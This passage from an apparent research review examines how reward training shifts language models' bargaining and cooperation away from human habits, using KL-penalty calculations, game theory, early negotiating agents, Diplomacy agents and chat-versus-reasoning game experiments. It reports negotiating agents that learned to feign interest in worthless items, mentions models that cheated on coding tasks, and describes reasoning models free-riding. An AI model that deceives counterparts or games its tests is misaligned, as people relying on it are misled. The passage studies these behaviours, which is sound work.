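| Sometimes refuses | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.59 | under 0.01 |
| Accepts everything | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Accepts everything | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Light training hardly changes the model in the first case. Stronger training almost eliminates the low offer and makes 40% the most common one, which is close to what human proposers offer on average. Equally strong training with a compliant responder produces a model that offers 20% nine times out of ten. So the claim that reward replaces human habits is incomplete unless it specifies the training partner.

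Training with one partner can also make a model do worse with the next. If the proposer trained on the compliant responder later meets the one that sometimes refuses, it will earn about 0.42 on average, less than the 0.51 the untrained model would have earned.

The formula also shows when training replaces an old habit. In the first case, the 40% offer earns only 0.07 more than the even split, but the even split starts out 2.8 times as likely. The two become equally common when exp(0.07 ÷ β) equals 2.8, at a β of about 0.068, and below that the 40% offer is more common. The stronger the initial habit and the smaller the gain from changing it, the lower β must be for training to replace it.

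### How far developers let models move

Developers have less reason to hold a model near its starting point when they can check results. A reward model learns from ratings of text like the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as the text changes. The KL penalty keeps the text similar enough for the scores to remain useful. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains this and suggests that checkable rewards may make the penalty unnecessary. *LoongRL* (2025) sets β, the weight on the penalty, at 0.001. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, drops the penalty on the grounds that reasoning models can move far from their starting point anyway.

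Taken literally, a β of 0.001 would leave nothing of the proposer's earlier behaviour, because an advantage of 0.07 in reward would multiply the odds of the better offer by exp(70), or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. For rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, with a small enough β, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model, and training tends towards repeating a few valid answers.

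Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that developers rarely train a model until it stops changing, so it usually stays fairly close to its starting behaviour even without a penalty. They therefore consider the formula a reasonable approximation. But because training stops early, the β in a published recipe is a poor guide to how far the model moved, and researchers would have to measure that distance directly.

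### Rewards for bargaining and rewards for other tasks

The worked example describes a direct effect, in which the model learns from the results of its own offers. Most training of leading models probably includes little such learning. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the large laboratories are betting that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings will produce general problem-solving skill. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from the same outlet, reports that data companies hire experts for work such as polishing Word documents, preparing legal files for mergers and writing market research. If such training changes how a model bargains, the change is a spillover effect.

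The KL formula cannot predict spillover. A reward for correct mathematics contains no term for the size of an offer, so it does not favor an offer of 20% over one of 50%. The model's bargaining can still change because the same weights produce its mathematics and its offers. This could happen in at least three ways, which would affect bargaining differently.

First, the model may get better at planning while its motives stay the same. It could predict what the other side will accept and stop making needlessly generous offers, but still give fairness as much weight as before when its user asks for a fair price.

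A second possibility is that training changes the model's character more broadly, so that a model that learned to do whatever passes a test also does whatever closes a deal. Byrnes fears this spillover, and the most relevant evidence comes from models that learned to cheat on coding tasks.

The model may also forget what it learned earlier. *APO* (2025) compares models that reason about images, trained with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse as it lost earlier knowledge, and it did consistently worse on general tests. Bargaining habits could fade in the same way if they aren't rewarded. It isn't obvious how this would change bargaining results, because the model might lose a habit of splitting evenly or the ability to keep track of a price limit.

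Direct training on bargaining is limited because negotiations with real people are hard to repeat. The Dwarkesh Podcast argues that a good training task must be repeatable as well as checkable, so that thousands of copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point. A developer can copy a software project for each attempt, but can't ask a real supplier to have the same conversation thousands of times. Most bargaining partners in large-scale training will therefore be simulated, often by other language models. If those models give in easily, training will resemble the last row of the table.

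### Whether chat models' habits are human habits

The first premise is only roughly right, since Shapira and colleagues found that tuning had already moved models' predictions away from human bargaining. Byrnes adds that training text is a poor sample of human behavior, because it contains a lot of fiction and other material that doesn't record what people actually do.

Raters also differ in what they approve of. Korbak and colleagues note that in two well-known projects, the people who compared answers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Many of these projects recruited raters from only one or two regions. Two developers could both reward helpfulness and still train chat models toward different standards of reasonable compromise, which may be one reason offers varied so much among chat models.

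Some chat models have also learned indirectly from outcome-based training. Many researchers use DeepSeek-V3 as the chat counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how its developers used models from the R1 series to help teach it to reason, a process called distillation. If V3 and R1 bargain alike, reward training may change little, or both models may already contain its effects.

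These problems weaken the premise, but they don't justify the extrapolation. The argument requires only that chat models' habits came from something other than success in bargaining, and none of the evidence contradicts that.

### Drawing out old habits or creating new ones

The premise about selection has drawn much more debate. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after training on checkable tasks. The base model could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. On this account, training increases the frequency of good answers that the base model could already give.

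*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disagrees, presenting theory and experiments in which a model improves at simple steps until it can join them into long solutions that the base model did not produce. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* likewise says that more reinforcement learning can enable tasks that a model couldn't do before, however long it was allowed to think. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because whether to call the result a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition. If each step of a ten-step plan succeeds half the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time.

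For bargaining, the answer matters less than it does for mathematics. Human text already contains hard bargaining, including extreme opening offers, invented rivals and false deadlines, so training can turn a generous model into a tough one without producing new tactics. In the worked example, the 20% offer had a probability of 0.05 before training and 0.89 after, which makes it only about 18 times as likely. The "drawing out" view therefore doesn't support applying chat-model results to trained agents. It does suggest that people will still recognise a trained negotiator's tactics for some time, even if it uses them in different proportions.

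Inherited habits also survive where they don't affect the reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues emphasise that ideal reinforcement learning leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a model phrases a 40% offer politely nine times out of ten, and the responder doesn't care about the phrasing. Training changes how often the model offers 40%, but nine in ten of those offers should still be polite. If courtesy helps to close deals, as it did for the warm agents that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a reward for profit will strengthen it. In practice, training tends to concentrate a model's output on a few kinds of answer, so some of the variety may disappear by accident.

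### How much training is enough

The third premise depends on quantities that companies seldom publish. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for the base model. The share has grown since. By 2026, individual experiments on how to scale the method could take between 10,000 and 100,000 processor-hours. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that the data company Scale AI now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

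SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's improvements over 18 months came from later training alone. If so, comparing GPT-4o with o3 holds pretraining constant, which most comparisons between chat and reasoning models cannot do.

Computing time overstates how much a model learns from rewards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that text prediction gives the model something to learn from at every token, while a reward for a result may give it a single score after thousands of tokens. Byrnes uses invented figures for a hard proof to compare how much each stage of training contributes. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a base model with 0.1%, a model after preference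 tuning with 1%, and a reasoning model with 30%. In this example, text prediction accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten by which the probability rises, and outcome-based training for only one and a half.

This argument is a persuasive account of where ability comes from, but it is poor evidence that bargaining habits survive the change of training. A model can get nearly all its competence from human text and still no longer divide money as people do, because a change in habits can be very small by the same measure. The shift towards low offers in the table took a change of little more than a factor of ten.

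A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay raised a different objection, that a model that starts from human imitation may become strongly goal-directed and still have human-like goals. Byrnes replies that over a very long period of open-ended learning, selection for results would dilute the influence of human text until almost nothing remained. That reply concerns something like centuries of progress inside a sealed simulation, so it does not settle what a few months of reinforcement learning on coding tasks will do.

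Experience so far gives the objection some support. The 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was prompted by the interviewer's surprise at how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. However, an agent that is friendly to its user is not necessarily fair to a counterpart. For example, an agent sent to buy a car can treat the dealer mercilessly while obliging the buyer.

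### Whether preference tuning restores the old manners

Developers keep preference tuning when they adopt checkable rewards. *What Broke & Why* advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, but concedes that general helpfulness mostly can't be checked, so learned rewards still have a role, as they did in the last round of DeepSeek-R1's training. A training stage that uses learned rewards could make a hard bargainer more generous.

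The KL formula gives a rough estimate of how much a final stage of tuning changes the model's offers. Take the proposer that offers 20% with probability 0.89, and suppose that raters would score the three offers 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, with the 20% offer scored lowest. Tuning on those scores with β at 0.2 brings the probabilities to 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. The model becomes much fairer, but it still makes the low offer six times as often as the original model did. In this idealised calculation, the effects of the two stages multiply, so their order makes no difference. The result depends on the strength of each stage and the size of the differences in reward.

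That calculation assumes that raters look at the size of the offer. If they see only one friendly message, they may rate its tone and ignore the price. The resulting agent would be as polite as a chat model but offer the same terms as a payoff-driven agent. Experiments that measure only politeness could not distinguish it from a chat model.

### When reward favours cooperation

Selection by reward can produce behaviour that looks unselfish. One example is ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier ($3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, $5 for a lone defector), played against a partner that cooperates until the agent first defects and then always defects. An agent that defects from the start gets $5 once and $1 nine times, for a total of $14. One that always cooperates gets $30, so training on profit would strongly favour cooperation.

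It would favour cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth even more, because this earns $32 and the partner has no chance to respond. If the developer divides the totals by 50, full cooperation gets a reward of 0.60 and defecting only in the last round gets 0.64. Training with β at 0.05 then multiplies the odds of last-round defection, relative to full cooperation, by only 2.2. At 0.01 it multiplies them by 55. Moderate training could leave an agent that still cooperates to the end, as it did before training, while stronger training on the same game removes cooperation in the last round.

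Byrnes also argues that if following norms serves an agent's interests in 95% of situations, it is a mistake to expect the agent to follow them in the other 5%. Many people do expect this, which Byrnes attributes to human social instincts. A language model might acquire something like those instincts by imitating people, so the expectation is less clearly mistaken for a language model than for an agent that has learned from reward alone. The dictator game can test whether a model follows norms when doing so doesn't serve its interests, because the other player cannot retaliate.

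### Limits that do not depend on training

Some conclusions about bargaining do not come from observing chat models, so a change of training cannot make them obsolete in the same way. The best known is the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that some worthwhile deals must fail when limits are private. It applies when a buyer and a seller each know only a probability distribution for the other's limit, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.

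One procedure secures every worthwhile deal, but only with a subsidy. Both sides report their limits. If the buyer's is higher, they trade, and the buyer pays the seller's limit while the seller receives the buyer's. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither can gain by lying. But an outsider has to pay the difference between the two limits each time, which is the entire surplus.

Suppose there is no subsidy and each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. The best procedure then completes a trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents. It secures about 84% of the available surplus but only 56% of the worthwhile deals, because each deal it misses would have produced a surplus of less than 25 cents. The result covers free-form haggling as well as formal auctions, because any outcome that self-interested parties reach by haggling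 could also come from a procedure in which they report their limits honestly.

The theorem applies however the parties learned to bargain, provided that they pursue their own gain and respond well to each other's strategies. A chat model that reveals its limit when asked can complete deals that two shrewd negotiators would lose. Training that makes both sides more strategic could therefore lower the deal rate while increasing their skill, so a high deal rate between two chat models is a poor guide to how often more strategic agents will reach a deal.

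Private information is only one source of failure. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni sets it aside, assumes that agents can make fully believable commitments, and asks how they might still end up in conflict. Two agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each will bargain through a "program", a procedure that can respond to information about the other's program. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. The first phase ends at time T, when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. Before T, an agent can commit to a restriction on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. After T, the agents state their demands. If Alice demands 50% and Bob demands 70%, the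 demands are incompatible and each takes its outside option, which may be to walk away or to fight.

DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why Bob may refuse to look at Alice's program before making his demand, even though looking would let him choose a compatible one. Alice can write her program to demand more from anyone who looked, since looking suggests a willingness to adapt. Suppose that looking would leave Bob with 30% for certain, while an uninformed demand for half would succeed two times in three and otherwise yield nothing. The uninformed demand is worth 33% on average, so Bob may prefer it despite the risk of conflict. A program that automatically lowers its demand after a clash has the same problem, because Alice can demand more from such programs.

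DiGiovanni's model does not assume that agents maximise expected utility or play a Nash equilibrium. One objection is that capable agents would learn to predict each other and reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that the agents' past behaviour may come from different circumstances with lower stakes, and that an agent may have an incentive not to resolve its uncertainty before it commits. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also argues that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands, because they may start from different beliefs or reason differently. Training that improves agents' individual skill would therefore not necessarily prevent incompatible demands.

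The model is this general because it predicts less. It identifies a way bargaining can fail, but doesn't predict a price, surplus share or probability of conflict. It also leaves out developers' strategic choices, such as whether to train agents to cooperate. DiGiovanni does, however, list a published norm of impartial bargaining among the partial commitments an agent could make. Training would still influence which programs agents choose and what they believe about each other. DiGiovanni says the rules of thumb that current AIs find intuitive may be evidence of how later AIs will bargain, but that it is hard to say how strong this evidence is.

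## Earlier negotiating agents trained by imitation and by reward

Years before reasoning models existed, researchers trained networks to negotiate, usually first by copying people and then by reward based on the results of the networks' own negotiations. Comparing a network before and after the reward training shows the direct effect of reward more cleanly than comparing two commercial models.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

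In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two players exchange messages to divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player had private values for the objects, which added up to 10 points, and the two players could never both get all 10. If they didn't agree, both scored zero.

The imitation agent learned from 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluently but was too willing to compromise, much like later chat models. The reward-trained agent started as a copy of it, then held about 4,000 simulated negotiations with the imitation agent and learned from its own score in each. In tests of planning, the agent drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each candidate, and sent the one with the best average score. Planning doesn't change the model's weights, so it is this experiment's closest equivalent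 to turning reasoning on.

Scores in the table count failed negotiations as zero, except in the last column.

| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score against people | People's score | Deal rate with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reward | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
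| Reward with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reward training raised the agent's score against its training partner from 5.4 to 7.1 but slightly lowered its score against people. Lewis and colleagues state that their reward-trained agents outperformed the imitation agent with people, but this is true only of the score per completed deal. The agent with both reward training and planning also outscored its human partners, but it completed so few deals that its overall score was no higher than the imitation agent's. The agent that used planning without reward training had the highest overall score against people.

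The agents trained or planned against an imitation agent that gave in too easily. They tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked on the imitation agent, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

When the team trained both agents by reward at once, their messages also drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on the final division, so two agents learning together could start using words in ways people wouldn't understand. To prevent this, the team kept the partner fixed and added a round of imitation after every four reward updates. The agents still sometimes opened a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated people. The team suggests that the agents had learned from human conversations that such openings usually come just before a deal.

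The best-known finding is that agents pretended to want items that were worthless to them. In one conversation, an agent with both reward training and planning valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It asked for the hats and four books, and when the human refused, it gave up the books and kept both hats. It scored 10 and the human 6. Lewis and colleagues call this deception and say the agents learned it without anyone designing it, since the people in the training data were generally honest. They report numerous cases but no rate, and do not say whether the imitation agent did this less often. The agent in the hats example never made a false statement, but it demanded something it didn't need, as human hagglers also do.

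### Haggling over second-hand goods

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used a more realistic task. Its dataset, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over real listings from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The buyer had a private target price. If a bicycle was listed at $100 and the buyer's target was $70, a sale at $70 gave the buyer a utility of 1 and the seller −1, while a sale at $85 gave both zero. During reward training, a failed negotiation counted as −1.

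The team trained two kinds of agent, one of which chose every word itself. After this agent was trained with rewards for utility, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. People who chatted with it rated its behaviour 1.7 out of 5 for how human it was, compared with 3.0 for the same design trained only by imitation.

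The other kind of agent separated strategy from wording. Rules reduced each incoming message to a simple move, such as "propose $150". A trained network chose the next move, and a third component took a suitable sentence from a human conversation and filled in the price. Reward training changed only the choice of moves, so it could not make the sentences worse. The version trained for utility scored 2.8 for humanlike behaviour, compared with 3.3 for the imitation version.

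The reward-trained agent learned to name its price and refuse to move, because its simulated partner often gave in after a few turns. With people, it got its full target price in the deals it completed, for an average utility of 1.00 compared with 0.06 for the imitation version. But it completed deals in only 22% of negotiations, compared with 84% for the imitation version. If each failed negotiation counts as −1, as it did in training, its average result with people was about −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the imitation version. The agent did much worse on its training objective once its partner was a person instead of a simulation. A version that combined imitation with a handwritten rule to split the difference did slightly better than either, at about −0.08.

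Like a reward for selfish goals, a reward for fairness can produce a strategy that works only with the training partner. He and colleagues also rewarded an agent for reaching equal outcomes. When it negotiated with people, the average gap between the two sides' utilities was 0.56, compared with 0.12 for the version trained by imitation.

### Diplomacy without human examples

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. A player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Units are equally strong, so a successful attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, note that the game's design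 prevents anyone from winning without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network to imitate human games and then trained it further by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. The two versions were about equally strong. After self-play, the agent supported other players' units somewhat more often, but the share of this support that decided whether a move succeeded fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

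In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used no human examples. Their agent, DORA, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 78% against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, an even share of the score is one seventh, or 14.3%. One DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA had learned a style of play that worked well among its own copies but poorly with other agents. The team then trained a second DORA the same way from a different random start. Each version scored only 3% to 8% when it played alone among six copies of the other, so the incompatibility also arose between agents trained by the same method, not only between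 DORA and an agent built on human games.

### Why conventions matter in one game and not in the other

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that protects them against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. Self-play can find such strategies without human data, because opponents can't gain an advantage by playing in unfamiliar ways. The protection depends on the quality of the training, however. A program trained specifically to beat DORA in the two-player game won about 90% of the time.

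When players need to cooperate, there may be many good ways to play, each of which works only if the other players expect it. In Diplomacy, it may not matter which of two allies attacks and which supports, but the plan fails if both do the same thing. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom even if another rule would work just as well.

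Bargaining belongs with the cooperative games, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down how much of $10 they want, and get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, but so is $7 for the buyer and $3 for the seller. An agent that settles on the $7/$3 split in self-play averages $5 across the two roles, so its training would not reveal that it does badly against people who always ask for $5. Against them, it gets nothing as buyer and $3 as seller, an average of $1.50.

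### Planning held close to human play

Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, a planning method that improves on imitation without losing human conventions. The agent plans each move by balancing the expected result against a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play. In no-press Diplomacy, this agent was much stronger than one trained only by imitation, and it predicted human moves equally well.

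In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players balance good results against human habit, and that some lean more towards habit than others. It chooses its own moves with a very small penalty, so it is freer than they are to depart from human habit.

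The team ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player game, was about average here, coming 32nd with 13%.

A fourth agent, much like the negotiators in the earlier bargaining experiments, was trained purely for reward against a fixed imitation of human players. It came sixth with 23%, so training against imitated people can work well with real ones. Each agent played 50 games and the standard errors were about 4 percentage points, so we can't conclude from the tournament that Diplodocus was better than this agent or than the best people.

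To test whether starting from human play is enough, the team also trained an agent to imitate people and then continued its training by self-play without a penalty. As self-play continued, the agent became worse at predicting human moves, and it scored 15% against a mixed group of agents, compared with 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. This supports the argument that enough reward training can outweigh habits learned from people. It also shows that losing those habits can make an agent less successful, so developers who want good results with people have a reason to preserve some of them.

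### Cicero and the role of conversation

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's agent for the full version of Diplomacy, in which players exchange private written messages. Like the Craigslist agent, Cicero separated strategy from wording. Reinforcement learning trained the part that evaluated positions and chose moves, with a penalty for departing from human play. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turned the planned moves into messages. That model learned by imitating human players and was never rewarded for writing messages that won games.

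Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Later work suggests that conversation contributed little to this success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and 180 games among copies of Cicero. Cicero won nearly all the games against people, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a machine. In the games among copies, three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful kind of communication gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, which was indistinguishable from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of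 Cicero may have less need to persuade each other than people do, but the result fits the games with people. Cicero is good evidence that strategy trained by reward can work within human conventions, but much weaker evidence about bargaining through conversation.

### How far these results apply to large language models

The negotiators from 2017 and 2018 were tiny by current standards. The network in Lewis and colleagues' experiment had no general language training, and 76% of the messages that its imitation version wrote in self-play were copied word for word from the training conversations. Such a network has few other ways to phrase a message when reward training moves it away from familiar sentences. A large model can state a firm price in many ways, and its training text describes many kinds of bargainers, so it may be less likely to collapse into repetition. Large models can still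 drift, however. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages when it was trained to produce correct answers.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on the starting model. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the item-division game by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own above-average negotiations. Its score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Before training, it had reached agreement with people in only 13% of games, and it often made up items or forgot its own values. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and closing deals, which helps with any partner. The 2017 agent could already close deals, so becoming stubborn could hurt its results more.

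The Diplomacy agents were specialised in a different way. They chose from a fixed list of orders, and most could do nothing else. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can now play the full game, including messages, without special training. They also know human conventions from their training text, knowledge that DORA never had. A model could keep that knowledge after reward training and use it to predict people, even if it no longer followed those conventions itself. Diplodocus could also predict people, but only because its developers built a model of human play into its planning.

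An agent's success also depends on its partner. These studies measured success mainly with people, while a purchasing agent may deal mostly with other companies' agents. Human conventions would then matter only as far as those agents still followed them. The two versions of DORA show that agents trained separately can fail to cooperate even when their training method is identical. Language models from different developers may avoid this because they learn from much of the same human text, but none of these experiments tested that.

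## Chat and reasoning models in games of cooperation and punishment

The early negotiating agents showed the direct effect of reward. For large reasoning models, spillover from training on other tasks probably matters more, but it is hard to isolate in a price negotiation, where skill and wording also affect the result. Several teams have therefore looked for it in simpler games, giving chat models and reasoning models the same instructions.

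### Five pairs of models in six games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested five families of models. For OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, they compared a chat model with a separate reasoning model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, they compared each model with its reasoning off and on. Each version played six games, with 100 trials of each.

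In three of the games, the model could give up points to benefit others: the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player started with 100 points and could keep them or give them to a partner, who received double. If both players gave, each ended with 200 points, and if both kept, each ended with 100. If only one gave, that player ended with nothing and the other with 300.

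The other three games measured willingness to punish. As responder in the ultimatum game, the model set the lowest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and could sacrifice 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, one player took points from another, and the model, as an observer, could sacrifice 6 points to punish the taker.

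All figures in the table are points or trials out of 100. The arrow runs from the chat model to the reasoning model, or from reasoning off to reasoning on.

| Models | Points given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Lowest offer accepted | Punished own partner | Punished as third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
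| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

The reasoning version was less generous in all fifteen comparisons in the first three games, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning on reasoning took Qwen3-30B from full cooperation to none, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in 96 trials, down from 100. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, cooperated in 3 trials, far fewer than Claude with reasoning on. V3 had learned from R1-series models, but even allowing for that, knowing whether a model was a chat or a reasoning model would not have been enough to predict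 how it played.

The reasoning models were not consistently payoff-driven either. As dictator, o1 gave away 42 points on average and kept everything in only 16 trials, yet it defected in 84 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. This is possibly because the prisoner's dilemma has a textbook solution, mutual defection, which a model trained to find correct answers may reproduce. Li and Shirado did not test this explanation.

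DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 28 points as dictator here, but almost nothing in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues. The wording may explain part of the difference. Li and Shirado ended their prompts by stating that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain, and a player who might meet the same partner again has a selfish reason to be generous.

Reasoning versions were less willing to punish their own partner in all five families, but third-party punishment fell in three families and rose slightly in two. Of the six games, the ultimatum game is the closest to bargaining. The lowest offer o1 would accept in that game was slightly below GPT-4o's, a difference that could be due to chance, while R1's minimum was more than twice V3's. R1's higher minimum would make sense for a payoff-driven responder that expected to meet the proposer again, because a reputation for refusing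 low offers can lead to better ones.

### Ten rounds in mixed groups

To test whether defecting earned more points, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran 100 games with each mix. The agents received the results of each round but not the total number of rounds.

All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals are consistent with counting only the points a group gained beyond those it started with, which would be 4,000 if everyone contributed in every round. If so, the GPT-4o groups achieved about 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups less than 19%.

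Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. Suppose two GPT-4o agents each contribute their 100 points and two o1 agents keep theirs. The pot of 200 doubles to 400, so each player receives 100. The o1 agents end the round with 200 points and the GPT-4o agents with 100. If all four had contributed, everyone would have ended with 200, so the o1 agents earn more than their partners but no more than members of a fully cooperative group.

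This advantage also shrank. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, especially in groups with more o1 agents, while o1 contributed slightly more. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. A skilled payoff-driven player would consider that free-riding drives partners away. The o1 agents earned little when playing among themselves, which suggests that they were better at working out the payoff of a single round than at sustaining a profitable relationship.

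### Reasoning before the answer and training by reward

o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o. Either o1's written reasoning or its training by reinforcement learning could explain the difference, but comparing the two models can't show which one does.

In Li and Shirado's first experiment, GPT-4o contributed less often in the public goods game when prompted to reason in a set number of steps, without any new training. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but the rate dropped sharply with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. In one example with five steps, GPT-4o compared the results of contributing and of keeping its points, then ended by considering its self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to maximise anything. Such a comparison makes the selfish argument explicit, because keeping the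 100 points always leaves a player 50 points better off in that round than contributing would.

In the public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and 33% when it reasoned in fifteen steps, while o1 cooperated in 20%. The gap between the last two rates is small for 100 trials each, and o1's own reasoning may also differ from the reasoning prompted in GPT-4o. The experiment did not test o1 without reasoning. If o1 still defected, its training would have changed even its immediate response. If it cooperated, the training might matter mainly because it makes the model reason.

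Each type of comparison answers a different question:

- Comparing two separate models, such as GPT-4o and o1, gives the combined effect of reward training, written reasoning and anything else the developer changed. This is useful to someone choosing between the two products, but it doesn't identify a cause.
- Switching reasoning on and off in one model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, isolates the effect of written reasoning in that model, but any effect of training that appears in both settings cancels out.
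- Prompting a chat model to reason shows what written reasoning does without reward training. It can't show whether such training would change the content of the reasoning or how strongly the model follows it.

To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to compare versions of one model from before and after a training stage, using the same instructions and answer format. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares versions this way in seven families of open models. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after further preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, giving a short rationale before each choice.

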